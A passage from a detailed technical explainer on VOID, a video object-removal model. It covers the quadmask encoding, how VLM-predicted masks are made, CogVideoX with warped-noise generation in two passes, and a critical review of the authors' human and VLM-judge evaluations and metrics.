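| 255 | White | Everything else, to be kept | The wall and most of the floor |

The affected area includes shadows and reflections as well as moving things. On a demo page for the model, Motamed and colleagues list "new and old trajectories" as part of this area. Both are necessary because the ball has to disappear from the child's hands and appear somewhere else.

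To write this as a formula, treat each mask as a set of pixels in one frame. $M_o$ is the object to remove. $M_a^{\text{orig}}$ is where the affected objects are in the original clip, and $M_a^{\text{count}}$ is where they would be in the counterfactual video. The affected area is the union of the last two:

$$M_a = M_a^{\text{orig}} \cup M_a^{\text{count}}$$

The quadmask $M_q$ then gives each pixel $p$ the value

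$$M_q(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \in M_o \setminus M_a \\ 63 & \text{if } p \in M_o \cap M_a \\ 127 & \text{if } p \in M_a \setminus M_o \\ 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Compressing or resizing a video can shift its greys slightly, which matters when a grey stands for a category. *pipeline_void.py*, which Netflix posted with the model, rounds each pixel back to one of the four values. Values up to 31 become 0, higher values up to 95 become 63, those above 95 and up to 191 become 127, and the rest become 255. The code then flips the scale and divides by 255, so the video model receives about 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.

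When the code shrinks a mask, pixels on the border between the removed object and the background can average out at about 127, which rounds to the value for "affected". The resulting thin rim of mislabeled pixels probably does no harm, since the model has to blend the new picture into the old one there anyway.

### The child and the ball on a grid

Take one frame from shortly after the catch and divide it into four rows and five columns. The child fills the whole of column 3. The ball flew in from the right and is now in the child's hands, in row 2, column 4. Writing each cell as (row, column), and ignoring the child's shadow,

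$$M_o = \{(1,3), (2,3), (3,3), (4,3)\}, \qquad M_a^{\text{orig}} = \{(2,4)\}$$

Without the child, the ball would have carried on to the left and begun to drop. Its exact speed is hard to judge, so suppose the prediction allows for three cells:

$$M_a^{\text{count}} = \{(2,3), (3,3), (3,2)\}$$

The affected area therefore has four cells, two of which are also part of the child. The quadmask for this frame is:

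| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 255 | 255 | 0 | 255 | 255 |
| **Row 2** | 255 | 255 | 63 | 127 | 255 |
| **Row 3** | 255 | 127 | 63 | 255 | 255 |
| **Row 4** | 255 | 255 | 0 | 255 | 255 |

A trimask of the same frame would mark the child's four cells for removal and leave the other sixteen open to change, unless the user had marked the ball to be kept. The quadmask leaves only two of those sixteen cells open.

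The mask changes as the clip goes on. Some frames later, the ball would be lying on the floor in (4,1), while in the original clip the child is still holding it in (2,4). The affected area is now those two cells. Neither touches the child, so the child's whole column is black.

In a real mask, the child's outline follows the picture closely, while the predicted path consists of square blocks. Where the outline cuts through a block, the block's pixels get 63 inside the outline and 127 outside it.

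### From a few clicks to a quadmask

The program that makes these masks relies on Segment Anything, Meta's series of segmentation models, which identify the pixels that belong to an object. The user clicks a few points on the child, and Segment Anything 2 turns the clicks into $M_o$ for every frame.

It probably helps to spread the clicks out. *VOID VLM-Mask-Reasoner*, a public demo built on the released code, also draws a box around the clicked points, adds a margin of about a tenth on each side, and passes the box to Segment Anything 2. Three clicks on a person's chest would produce a box that leaves out the head and legs. In *PhyCoVE*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested VOID on a benchmark of physical edits. They automated the clicks and gave each object five points, one at its centre and four at its outermost pixels.

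The VLM then receives the clip and $M_o$ and returns a list describing the objects that the removal would affect. If the child is being removed, the list should include the ball.

Motamed and colleagues need to turn the VLM's descriptions into sets of pixels, which Segment Anything 2 can't do. Earlier models in the series took points, boxes or masks and outlined a single object per prompt, as Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAM 3*. Segment Anything 3 also accepts text prompts, which Meta says it can use to detect, segment and track objects. Motamed and colleagues use it to find everything on the VLM's list, which gives them $M_a^{\text{orig}}$.

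No segmentation model can outline the ball's new position, because the ball isn't there in any frame. So Motamed and colleagues use the VLM again, showing it $M_a^{\text{orig}}$ and the clip with a coarse grid drawn over it, and asking which cells in each frame may contain effects. A VLM answers in text, so it can name a cell much more easily than it can trace an outline. The listed cells form $M_a^{\text{count}}$, and the program merges the masks using the formula above.

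The blocks in the training masks imitate this grid, whose cells may be quite large. The demo sets the grid's minimum size to 8. If that means eight cells along the shorter side, a 672 × 384 pixel frame has 112 cells of 48 × 48 pixels each, and a distant ball would fill only a small part of one.

### How the released code differs from the paper

In the paper, Segment Anything 2 handles the clicks, Segment Anything 3 outlines the affected objects, and Gemini 3 Pro is the VLM. In the code repository, Motamed and colleagues say the mask program uses Segment Anything 2 and Gemini. They tell users to install Segment Anything 2 and don't mention Segment Anything 3.

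The instructions may be incomplete. The demo runs the repository's own code to run the VLM's analysis and merge the masks, and it uses Segment Anything 3 for the affected objects through a component written to match the repository's. The released code can therefore at least work with Segment Anything 3. However, the demo's default VLM is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which is not the model used for the paper's main results.

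The order of the steps differs too. The released program segments the clicked object, runs the VLM's analysis, makes the grey mask and then combines the two masks. The VLM therefore seems to finish its work before the program outlines any affected object. In the paper, the VLM receives those outlines before it predicts where the objects would go. Motamed and colleagues don't report whether this difference changes the masks, so masks made with the released code may not match those behind the published results.

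### The VLM predicts where, the video model decides how

A light grey patch of floor under a guitar means only that something there may change. The video model has to determine whether the guitar lands on its back or its side, how far it bounces, and what its underside looks like.

But the VLM also influences when things move, because it lists cells frame by frame. The marked cells give a rough path with rough timing. Like the falling mug, a guitar dropped from one metre should reach the floor in about five frames. If the VLM marks the floor only from the twentieth frame, the video model has to delay the fall or draw the guitar over pixels marked to keep.

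For instance, if the VLM marked a column of cells above the rising balloon, the video model still had to draw the balloon's movement but may not have had to work out which way it would go.

Splitting the work lets a user switch to another VLM without retraining the video model. Motamed and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model, but Gemini's masks led to the highest total score.

### When the VLM misses an affected object

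If the VLM leaves the guitar off its list, every pixel of the guitar outside the player's outline gets 255, the value for things to keep. VOID has learned from thousands of pairs to copy such pixels, so the guitar will probably be left hanging in the air, as it would be with an ordinary inpainting tool. *VideoPhysEdit* (2026), by largely the same team as PhyCoVE, found that VOID matched the reference videos more closely in PSNR than the other methods on removal tasks. The paper links this to the fact that VOID generates only the area of the removed object and the regions predicted to change. Copying everything else keeps an actor's face in the background intact, but it also means that VOID doesn't correct the VLM's mistakes.

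Partial misses can look stranger. In the domino clip, the VLM has to list each tile after the gap and the yellow block at the end. If it lists the tiles but not the block, the tiles should stay up while the block falls with nothing touching it. The VLM might also find the guitar but predict the wrong landing place. VOID could then clear the guitar from its old position but have no permitted place to put it, so it might vanish or stop at the edge of the grey area.

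Marking too much is probably less harmful. The blocks in VOID's training masks were larger than the real effects, so the model was trained on many light grey pixels that should stay the same. But if the VLM marked most of the frame, the quadmask would have the same problem as the trimask. In Motamed and colleagues' tests, a version of VOID trained with the whole frame open to change scored lower.

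Sometimes the mask doesn't mark the affected area. If the demo's Gemini request fails or the user has no access key, the demo shows a warning and saves a mask of only the removed object, though the file is still called a quadmask. A similar gap can arise in ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models. Its guide to VOID uses Segment Anything 3 to mask the target from a short label such as "person in blue jacket", but describes no step for finding other affected objects. ComfyUI has a component that converts a mask into the four levels, but converting a mask of the target doesn't identify other objects that the removal will affect, such as a guitar that will fall.

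Yue and colleagues tested VOID on simulated removals, using a scale where 0 means an object behaved as in the original clip and 1 means it changed fully as it should have. VOID averaged 0.92 for the removed object and 0.08 for the other objects, much as it would if the masks had missed those other objects. They made the masks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so poor masks are one possible explanation. The video model might equally have received good masks and failed to generate the new motion. Because the scores cover only the finished videos, identifying the cause would require checking the masks or rerunning the same clips with masks taken from the simulator.

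### Correcting the mask by hand

Motamed and colleagues released an editor for correcting masks. It shows the original video beside the quadmask, one frame at a time. Clicking a grid cell switches it between "affected" and "keep", and a second tool switches cells between "remove" and "keep". A brush adds or erases areas pixel by pixel, and a command copies the black or grey mask from the previous frame.

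To repair the hanging guitar, the user would first mark its original position in every frame, copying the marks between frames if the player stands still. They would then choose new cells for each frame of the fall, and could copy the landing place through to the end of the clip. The user would have to judge where the guitar would go and how fast, which is otherwise the VLM's job.

Rewriting the text prompt is quicker than correcting the mask, but ComfyUI's guide warns that a prompt cannot fix a fundamentally wrong segmentation. The prompt "A guitar falls to the floor" does not change any of the mask's white pixels to grey. Saving the corrected mask replaces the old file, and the user then has to run VOID again from the first pass.

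## Generating the new video in two passes

Once the quadmask is ready, VOID's video diffusion model generates the new clip in one or two passes. The first pass produces the new motion, such as the guitar's fall. The optional second pass regenerates the clip with the same motion to keep the moving objects from deforming.

### CogVideoX and its compressed video

Both passes use CogVideoX, a text-to-video model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) report in *CogVideoX* that they trained it on about 35 million short clips with written descriptions, plus two billion images. They filtered out clips with visible editing, shaky cameras or little movement, such as lectures. VOID uses a 5-billion-parameter version that Alibaba adapted for inpainting. Alibaba trained this version on 85-frame sequences at 8 frames per second, according to Alibaba PAI's *CogVideoX-Fun*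 (2024).

Generating every pixel directly would take a great deal of computing, so CogVideoX works on a compressed form of the video. An encoder network divides the height and width by 8 and the number of frames by 4, counting the first frame separately. It stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. For VOID's standard clip, 85 frames of 384 × 672 pixels, the compressed size is

$$\left(\frac{85-1}{4}+1\right) \times \frac{384}{8} \times \frac{672}{8} \times 16 = 22 \times 48 \times 84 \times 16$$

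That makes about 1.4 million numbers in place of 65.8 million colour values. A decoder network later turns the finished result back into pixels.

In between, a transformer removes the noise. It groups the compressed clip into 11,088 patches, each covering 16 × 16 pixels over about eight frames, and passes them through 42 layers. In every layer, each patch can draw on all the others. Many earlier models compared patches within a frame and then, separately, across time. Yang and colleagues point out that if a person's head moves far between two frames, such a model can't directly compare the head in those frames. A falling guitar would pose the same problem.

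The transformer also receives the original clip, the quadmask and a text prompt, which guide the edit. The encoder compresses the clip and the quadmask to the same grid as the noise, each with 16 numbers per position, according to ComfyUI's documentation. The clip supplies the guitar's appearance, even though the guitar has to end up somewhere else. A language model called T5 converts the prompt into vectors, which join the patches in one long sequence so that the words can also influence every patch.

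### Why VOID starts from Generative Omnimatte

Motamed and colleagues started training from the weights released with Generative Omnimatte, rather than Alibaba's, because that model could already separate an object from its shadow and follow a trimask. They also kept Generative Omnimatte's clip length, picture size and 50 noise-removal steps.

The choice of starting weights is sensible, but Motamed and colleagues report no comparison with others. Lee and colleagues found evidence that a video generator already links objects with their shadows, but they found it in Lumiere, so it doesn't show how strong that link is in CogVideoX.

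### The first pass: a believable path, a bent guitar

Motamed and colleagues write the first pass as

$$\hat{V}_{p1} = \text{VOID}(z, V, M_q), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $V$ is the original clip, $M_q$ is the quadmask, and $z$ is the starting noise. Each number in $z$ comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first pass usually gets the broad motion right. Objects fall when they lose their support, and objects that had been blocked keep moving. But they may change shape as they move. In one of the paper's examples, a guitar falls along a believable path, but its body and neck bend.

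Motamed and colleagues attribute the distortion to the relatively small base model and the lack of guidance from the original clip. The clip shows the guitar only in the player's hands, so VOID has to generate its position and angle at every moment of the fall. Nothing in the model represents the guitar as a solid object with a neck of fixed length. If the neck's angle doesn't quite match the body's, the guitar looks bent.

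CogVideoX produces similar distortions when it animates a still image without motion guidance, which suggests that VOID inherited the weakness. The paper doesn't test a larger base model, so it's unclear how much size matters. Compression may also contribute, because the guitar's fall lasts only about five frames and most of it could fit within the time span of a single patch.

Other teams have dealt with such distortions by training on the tracked paths of objects or by giving the model explicit motion instructions. Motamed and colleagues wanted to leave the base model's design unchanged, so they altered the starting noise.

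### Noise that moves with the picture

The method comes from *Go-with-the-Flow* by Burgert, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Netflix's Eyeline Studios. Normally, the noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next. Burgert and colleagues instead train the model on videos paired with noise that follows the motion in each video, so the model learns to move the picture to the right when the noise moves to the right.

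Their algorithm produces this warped noise as follows:

1. A program estimates the video's optical flow, both from each frame to the next and backwards.
2. The first frame gets ordinary random noise.
3. Each noise value moves along the forward flow to its place in the next frame.
4. Where several values land on one pixel, the algorithm adds them and rescales the sum. Values that already combine several earlier ones get more weight.
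5. Where no value lands, the algorithm follows the backward flow to a pixel in the previous frame. It splits that pixel's value and adds fresh randomness, so that the pieces differ.
6. After repeating this for every frame, the algorithm shrinks the noise to the compressed size.

For example, a falling guitar might cover rows 2 to 5 of a seven-pixel column in the first frame, then drop by one row while the background stays still.

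| Row | Noise in frame 1 | Noise in frame 2 | Source of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Background, unchanged |
| 2 | −1.20 | −0.28 | Part of row 2 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −1.41 | Part of row 2, moving with the guitar |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.70 | Row 3, moving with the guitar |
| 5 | −0.30 | 1.50 | Row 4, moving with the guitar |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.42 | Row 5 added to row 6 |
| 7 | −0.80 | −0.80 | Background, unchanged |

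The values 0.70 and 1.50 have moved down with the guitar. In row 6, the guitar's lower edge lands on background noise, and the new value is $(-0.30 + 0.90)/\sqrt{2} = 0.42$. Adding two independent values doubles the variance, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ brings it back to 1. The old value in row 2 has to fill two places. The algorithm halves it to −0.60, adds a random amount (0.40 here) for one place and subtracts the same amount for the other, then multiplies both results by $\sqrt{2}$. Only the guitar's edges need these adjustments, so a guitar a hundred rows tall would keep nearly all of its pattern.

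The rescaling matters because diffusion models learn from noise in which neighbouring values are unrelated. Burgert and colleagues measured this with Moran's I, which is close to 0 when neighbours are uncorrelated. Their noise scored 0.00014, while three standard ways of interpolating noise scored between 0.24 and 0.30 and gave poor pictures. They also rescale the noise when they shrink it. Averaging the 64 independent values in each block of 8 × 8 pixels divides the variance by 64, so they multiply the result by 8 to restore it.

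They can also loosen the link between noise and motion by mixing in fresh noise $\zeta$. If $Q$ is the warped noise and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1, the mixture is

$$Q' = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,Q + \gamma\,\zeta}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^2 + \gamma^2}}$$

Burgert and colleagues tested this by giving CogVideoX the first frame of a real video and noise that carried the motion of the remaining frames. They measured how closely the main object's position matched its position in the real video, where 1 is a perfect overlap. The original CogVideoX, with ordinary noise, scored 0.52. Their version scored 0.74 with $\gamma$ at 0.5, but only 0.50 with $\gamma$ at 0.9, when little of the warped noise remained.

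### The second pass

VOID takes its motion from the first pass's output. A program estimates the optical flow in $\hat{V}_{p1}$ and carries noise along it to produce $z_{\text{warp}}$. (ComfyUI's *VOIDWarpedNoise* names RAFT as the flow program, which Burgert and colleagues also used.) The model then generates the whole clip again:

$$\hat{V} = \text{VOID}_{\text{warp}}(z_{\text{warp}}, V, M_q)$$

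The original clip and the quadmask are the same as before. The first output affects the second only through its motion, so $\text{VOID}_{\text{warp}}$ never receives the picture of the bent guitar. It redraws the guitar from the original clip, along roughly the same path as in the first pass. If the guitar moved the wrong way in the first pass, it will probably do so again in the second.

$\text{VOID}_{\text{warp}}$ has its own checkpoint, or saved set of weights. To make it, Motamed and colleagues continued training the first-pass checkpoint on the same simulated pairs, with noise that followed the motion in each correct output. They set $\gamma$ to 0.3 by default. Burgert and colleagues typically use 0.2 to 0.5 to copy a real video's motion closely.

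It isn't obvious why this should straighten the guitar. In training, the noise follows rigid simulated objects, but in use it follows the bent guitar from the first pass, so the noise should bend too. Perhaps the model follows the noise loosely enough that its training on rigid objects keeps the guitar straight. Burgert and colleagues did find that their method gave good results even when users dragged a rough outline across a picture, although $\gamma$ was then higher, at 0.5 to 0.7.

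Netflix's posted code departs from the original method in how it resizes the noise. *pipeline_void.py* makes noise for a frame of 480 × 720 pixels, then resizes it to VOID's grid by linear interpolation, which correlates neighbouring values and reduces the variance. The code doesn't rescale the result to restore the lost variance. It also appears to crop about a seventh of the picture's width before estimating the motion, then stretch the noise over the full width, so motion near the sides would end up slightly out of place. The second checkpoint may work well despite this if its training noise went through the same steps.

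#### When the second pass runs

In the paper, the VLM that helps make the quadmask also selects clips for the second pass if removing the object would cause substantial new motion, such as a fall or a changed path. It selected 10 of the 75 real test clips, and Motamed and colleagues report higher scores on those ten after the second pass.

One reason the count is only ten, in a set full of collisions and supported objects, is that many of the removals prevent motion instead of creating it. Bowling pins stay upright when the ball is removed, and the blender stays off. VOID is less likely to bend an object that doesn't have to move.

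Users of the released code can choose whether to run the script for the second pass. Motamed and colleagues say the first pass is enough for most videos and recommend the second for better consistency on longer clips. The paper justifies the second pass on the grounds that newly moving objects bend, which would apply equally to a short clip of a falling guitar.

### The sentence that describes the outcome

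Neither equation includes the user's text prompt, though Motamed and colleagues list it as an input on VOID's model page. Users put the prompt in a file under the label "bg", for background. One example in the instructions, "A table with a cup on it," describes only what remains in the scene. The lime prompt, "A lime falls on the table," also describes what would happen, which its writer had already worked out.

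Lee and colleagues found some evidence that the wording matters little. The Lumiere version of Casper depended mainly on the video and the mask, and "empty scene" worked well as a prompt for different clips, though a wildly unrelated prompt about a rock concert could still affect the result. But Casper only had to remove shadows and fill in backgrounds. VOID may depend more on the words because the original clip doesn't show the lime falling. CogVideoX also learned from millions of videos with detailed descriptions, so the word "falls" probably influences the output somewhat.

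The code has a setting, called guidance, that strengthens the prompt. At each step the model makes one prediction using the prompt and another using a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid. If these predictions are $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$, the code combines them as

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

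With $w = 1$, the negative prompt cancels out and the model follows the prompt without extra emphasis. Motamed and colleagues use this value for the first pass but set $w$ to 6 in the second-pass script. In *pipeline_void.py*, the default negative prompt includes "Strange body and strange trajectory. Distortion." If the second-pass script uses the same text, the guidance itself pushes the model away from bent objects. Some of the improvement might then come from the guidance or the additional training rather than the warped noise.

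With a prompt like the one for the lime, VOID doesn't have to infer the outcome, but it still has to produce a convincing fall. This affects the comparison with Runway's Aleph, whose instructions also described the outcome. Motamed and colleagues don't give the prompts they used for VOID on the same clips. If those prompts also described the outcome, VOID's advantage would be that it draws the outcome better.

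The code uses a fixed random seed by default, so a user can easily test a neutral prompt by running the lime clip twice with the same noise and mask, changing only the wording. If the lime still falls with "A table with a lime," the verb wasn't needed to make it fall, though the mask may have helped.

### Working settings and limits

These are the defaults in the main code repository:

| Setting | First pass | Second pass |
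|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Ordinary | Warped |
| Noise-removal steps | 50 | 50 |
| Guidance, $w$ | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Frames processed together | 85 | 85 |
| Picture size | 384 × 672 | 384 × 672 |

*pipeline_void.py* takes only 30 steps by default, so users of the two versions may get different results from the same clip.

The first pass accepts up to 197 frames. It processes long clips in windows of 85 frames and combines the model's predictions where the windows overlap, a technique called multidiffusion. If a clip is too short, *pipeline_void.py* extends the clip and its masks by adding their frames in reverse order, starting from the last frame. It doesn't trim the extra frames from the result, so a user may have to cut them off.

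*pipeline_void.py* keeps the frames it receives but saves them at 12 frames per second unless the user chooses another rate. Film usually runs at 24, so a film clip would play at half speed. Choosing 24 would correct the playback speed, but objects might still fall at the wrong speed. A one-metre fall should take about eleven frames at that rate. If VOID has learned from its training clips that it takes about five, the guitar will fall too fast.

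For training, Motamed and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The repository doesn't give the training time.

Motamed and colleagues acknowledge that VOID's videos last only a few seconds. The maximum of 197 frames lasts about 16 seconds at 12 frames per second, or 8 seconds at film speed. The researchers also say the resolution could be better. A full high-definition frame (1920 × 1080) has eight times as many pixels as VOID's default, so an editor would have to enlarge the result considerably to match ordinary footage. They also list the trouble with unusual camera angles and close-ups as a limitation.

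## How VOID scored in its authors' tests and which parts mattered

Motamed and colleagues compared VOID with six other systems: ProPainter, DiffuEraser, MiniMax-Remover, ROSE, Generative Omnimatte and Runway's Aleph. They used 75 real clips, where people and VLMs judged what looked right, and 40 synthetic clips, where the correct result was known. They also ran VOID with less training data, a simpler mask or a different VLM to see how much each part added.

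### The human study

Twenty-five people each read brief instructions, watched three example removals, and then judged five clips picked at random from the 75. For each clip they could watch the original, a copy with the object to remove highlighted in green, and the outputs of all seven systems in random order. They had to choose the output that best showed how the scene should look after the removal. The team asked them to consider sharpness, blending, artefacts, consistency between frames, and whether the scene showed what would realistically happen.

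That produced 125 choices:

| System | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VOID | 81 | 64.8% |
| Runway | 23 | 18.4% |
| Generative Omnimatte | 14 | 11.2% |
| The other four together | 7 | 5.6% |

If people had chosen at random, each system would have received about 18 choices. Treating the 125 choices as independent, the standard error of VOID's share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.648 \times 0.352}{125}} \approx 0.043$$

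The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 percentage points, so the share could plausibly lie anywhere between 56% and 73%.

The choices aren't fully independent, though, because each person made five of them. Someone who cares mostly about sharpness may favour the same system every time, so their fifth choice adds less information than a choice by a new person would. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

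$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of choices per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's choices. Motamed and colleagues don't report $\rho$. If it were 0.2, the margin would grow to 11 points. In the worst case, $\rho = 1$, the study would amount to 25 independent choices and the margin would be 19 points. Even then, VOID's share would be at least 46%, far above Runway's, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain the lead.

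The 125 viewings were spread over 75 clips, so each clip had fewer than two viewings on average. A random draw would leave about 13 clips unwatched.

The 64.8% is how often participants preferred VOID's result to the other six, not how often VOID succeeded. They had to choose a favourite even if all seven results were poor, so VOID could win a clip in which its guitar fell unrealistically if the other six systems left the guitar hanging in the air. Because participants named only their favourite, a system that came second every time would have scored zero.

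The team also picked the clips, including many in which one object supports, blocks or hits another. This is reasonable because VOID was meant for such cases, but the older tools would probably have won more often on clips of people walking past a wall.

The three examples shown at the start are a bigger worry because they came from VOID's training pairs. Participants did need to learn the task, but these pairs follow VOID's own rule, so a mug that someone was holding always drops. Without the examples, some participants might have expected the mug to disappear with the person, or to stand on a table from the beginning. The examples showed them which answer the team had in mind, and VOID was the only one of the seven systems trained on that answer.

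Runway's Aleph also had some help because its instructions described the outcome, though VOID's prompts may have done the same. But Aleph had to find the object from a description, while VOID had a mask made from a user's clicks.

### Scores from three VLMs

The human study shows which result people preferred but not why, so the team also had three VLMs (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5) score every output.

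The scoring has two stages. In the first, the VLM judge receives the original clip and the name of the object to remove. The prompt includes examples, such as a mug that should fall when the person holding it is removed. The judge lists what the object touches or supports, what should physically happen without it, which shadows and reflections should disappear, and what should stay the same.

In the second stage, the judge receives an edited clip along with these notes, and gives it six scores from 0 to 5:

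- interaction physics, which the prompt marks as the primary score
- object removal
- background and artefacts
- consistency from frame to frame
- preservation of everything else
- sharpness

For physics, a result scores 5 if all the consequences of the removal are right, 4 if they are mostly right, and 3 if some are right and others wrong. It scores 1 if the system handled almost none of them. The six scores add up to a maximum of 30.

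Each cell below gives the physics score first and the total second:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOID | 3.66 / 26.13 | 3.19 / 23.16 | 2.64 / 24.49 |
| Runway | 2.61 / 25.05 | 1.85 / 20.21 | 2.03 / 22.79 |
| Generative Omnimatte | 2.30 / 24.34 | 1.33 / 19.23 | 2.19 / 23.44 |
| ROSE | 2.25 / 24.22 | 1.39 / 18.59 | 1.75 / 22.96 |
| MiniMax-Remover | 1.94 / 23.46 | 0.81 / 16.31 | 1.68 / 22.45 |
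| DiffuEraser | 1.48 / 22.53 | 0.97 / 17.00 | 2.19 / 23.04 |
| ProPainter | 0.82 / 19.05 | 0.76 / 14.55 | 1.93 / 22.21 |

VOID received the highest physics and total scores from all three judges. With Gemini as judge, physics accounts for 1.05 points of VOID's 1.08-point lead over Runway, whose clips scored slightly higher for background, consistency and sharpness. GPT-5.2 also gave VOID higher scores for object removal and preservation, which gave it a lead of nearly three points.

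VOID's physics scores are still modest. Gemini's average of 3.66 falls between "partly right" and "mostly right", and Qwen's 2.64 is below "partly right". Averages like these could come from many clips with small mistakes or from a mix of perfect clips and complete failures, a difference that would matter a lot to an editor.

Under the prompt, the physics score also includes shadow and reflection removal, not just motion. This may be why Gemini and GPT-5.2 rate ROSE and Generative Omnimatte well above ProPainter, even though none of the three can make a guitar fall after removing the guitarist. A system that removes the guitarist's shadow but leaves the guitar hanging in the air could get partial credit.

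Qwen seems to be the least discerning judge. It gave ProPainter a higher physics score than ROSE, although ProPainter leaves shadows in place, and it gave five of the seven systems a perfect 5.00 for preservation. The preservation scores may be high partly because the judge sees only the edited clip and its notes in the second stage. Without the original clip, a judge would struggle to notice that an actor's face had changed.

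#### Gemini on both sides

Gemini 3 Pro also made the masks for VOID. If it wrongly predicted that an object would stay still, it could leave that object out of the mask and later give VOID a higher score for not moving it. Errors shared by the masks and the scores can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.2 wasn't used to make the masks and gave VOID an even larger physics lead over Runway, 1.34 points. The human choices also produced the same top three as the Gemini and GPT-5.2 scores.

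#### How well VLMs judge physics

VLMs have a poor record at spotting physical errors in video. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared six months before VOID, tested several of them on 150 real videos and 150 generated ones that each contained a clear physical error, such as an object vanishing or passing through something solid. Human annotators then checked the VLMs' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o both accepted far too many of the impossible videos. Gemini was right about every real video but only 41.3% of the impossible ones, while GPT-4o was right about 84.7% of the real videos and 32.7% of the impossible ones.

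The judges in the VOID tests were newer models, but they may have shared some of this leniency. Leniency raises every system's score and tends to shrink the differences between them. It could also favour VOID, if judges are more likely to overlook the error when a guitar falls too slowly than when it hangs in the air.

The two-stage prompt probably helped. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open VLMs with human ratings of 439 generated robot videos. It measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a VLM scores a plausible video higher than an implausible one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many of the models were close to 0.5 when asked only whether a video was physically plausible. Asking about specific errors, such as objects floating or moving without contact, improved eight of the ten, and one Qwen model rose from 0.55 to 0.75 on the ordinary scenes.

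VOID's judges likewise had specific things to look for, but a written list of expected outcomes doesn't by itself make them reliable. In the second stage, they check a video against such a list, and the same Qwen model scored only 0.57 on a similar task in the same study. Milkey and colleagues stated a hidden property, such as tea as thick as molasses, told the VLM what outcome to expect, and asked whether the video showed it. VOID's judges may have had an easier task, because a mug lying on the floor is easier to recognise than thick tea.

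### Forty clips with a correct answer

People can also be satisfied with a result that looks right but is wrong. In Milkey and colleagues' tests with hidden properties, annotators rated 47 of 119 videos as plausible, but 34 of those ignored the property in the prompt. For example, tea that should have been thick poured like water. The real VOID clips have the same problem, because a fall that looks natural may end in the wrong place.

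In the synthetic test, Motamed and colleagues could compare each output with the correct video. Ten of the clips came from Lee and colleagues' earlier test of shadow and reflection removal. The other 30 came from Kubric and HUMOTO and included altered collisions and objects that fall when a person lets go.

| System | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) | VLM judge (of 30) |
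|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOID | 31.49 | 0.12 | 260 | 25.10 |
| MiniMax-Remover | 29.96 | 0.11 | 448 | 22.83 |
| Runway | 26.68 | 0.11 | 443 | 21.67 |
| ROSE | 29.21 | 0.13 | 480 | 21.62 |
| ProPainter | 30.48 | 0.10 | 471 | 21.38 |
| DiffuEraser | 30.11 | 0.12 | 497 | 21.30 |
| Generative Omnimatte | 29.44 | 0.12 | 438 | 20.40 |

VOID came first on every measure except LPIPS. It led only narrowly on DreamSim and DINOv2, which compare the content of frames at a higher level than pixels.

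#### PSNR and LPIPS

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the output's pixels and the correct ones. If $P$ is the largest value a pixel can have, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

VOID scored about one decibel higher than ProPainter, which corresponds to roughly a fifth less squared error. Runway came last, which is not surprising because it redraws the whole frame.

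LPIPS passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses, because people notice differences in texture and shape more than small differences in brightness. Like PSNR, it works one frame at a time. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) points out that measures of this kind don't capture consistency between frames.

Motamed and colleagues explain VOID's LPIPS score by arguing that the measure can give a model a worse score for correctly making an object fall. If a person holding a stick is removed, a model that makes the stick fall at the wrong speed may score worse than one that deletes the stick. The effect is easiest to see with squared error. A stick in the wrong place produces two errors, a stick where there should be wall and wall where there should be a stick. Deleting the stick leaves only the second error.

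| Output | Squared error during the fall | Squared error after landing |
|---|---|---|
| Stick falls at the wrong speed but lands correctly | $2Ac^2$ | 0 |
| Stick vanishes | $Ac^2$ | $Ac^2$ |
| Stick hangs in the air | $2Ac^2$ | $2Ac^2$ |

During the fall, then, the vanishing stick has half the error, so it scores 3 decibels higher if everything else matches. A stick that falls at the wrong speed scores no better than one that never falls. LPIPS doesn't add up errors in quite this way, but it also compares matching positions, so a misplaced stick worsens the score both where it appears and where it should be.

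The order changes after the landing. Most household falls last only a few frames, and a stick that ends up in the right place should score better for the rest of the clip. The team's explanation therefore works best for sticks that bounce or roll to the wrong spot, because both errors then last until the end. It may well partly explain VOID's LPIPS score, but PSNR has the same weakness and VOID came first on it, so something else, such as slight changes in texture, could also be involved.

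Motamed and colleagues give another example of how these measures mislead. In one clip, ProPainter and DiffuEraser left a clear shadow of the removed object, yet both beat VOID on LPIPS, DreamSim and DINOv2. DiffuEraser's LPIPS was 0.082 and VOID's was 0.108. VOID did better only on PSNR, by 28.96 to 28.14. They chose this clip to make the point, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

#### FVD

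VOID's clearest lead is on FVD, or Fréchet Video Distance. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced it to measure motion as well as the quality of single frames. A network that has learned to recognise human actions turns each video into a list of 400 numbers. FVD then compares two whole sets of videos through the averages of these numbers and the way they vary together:

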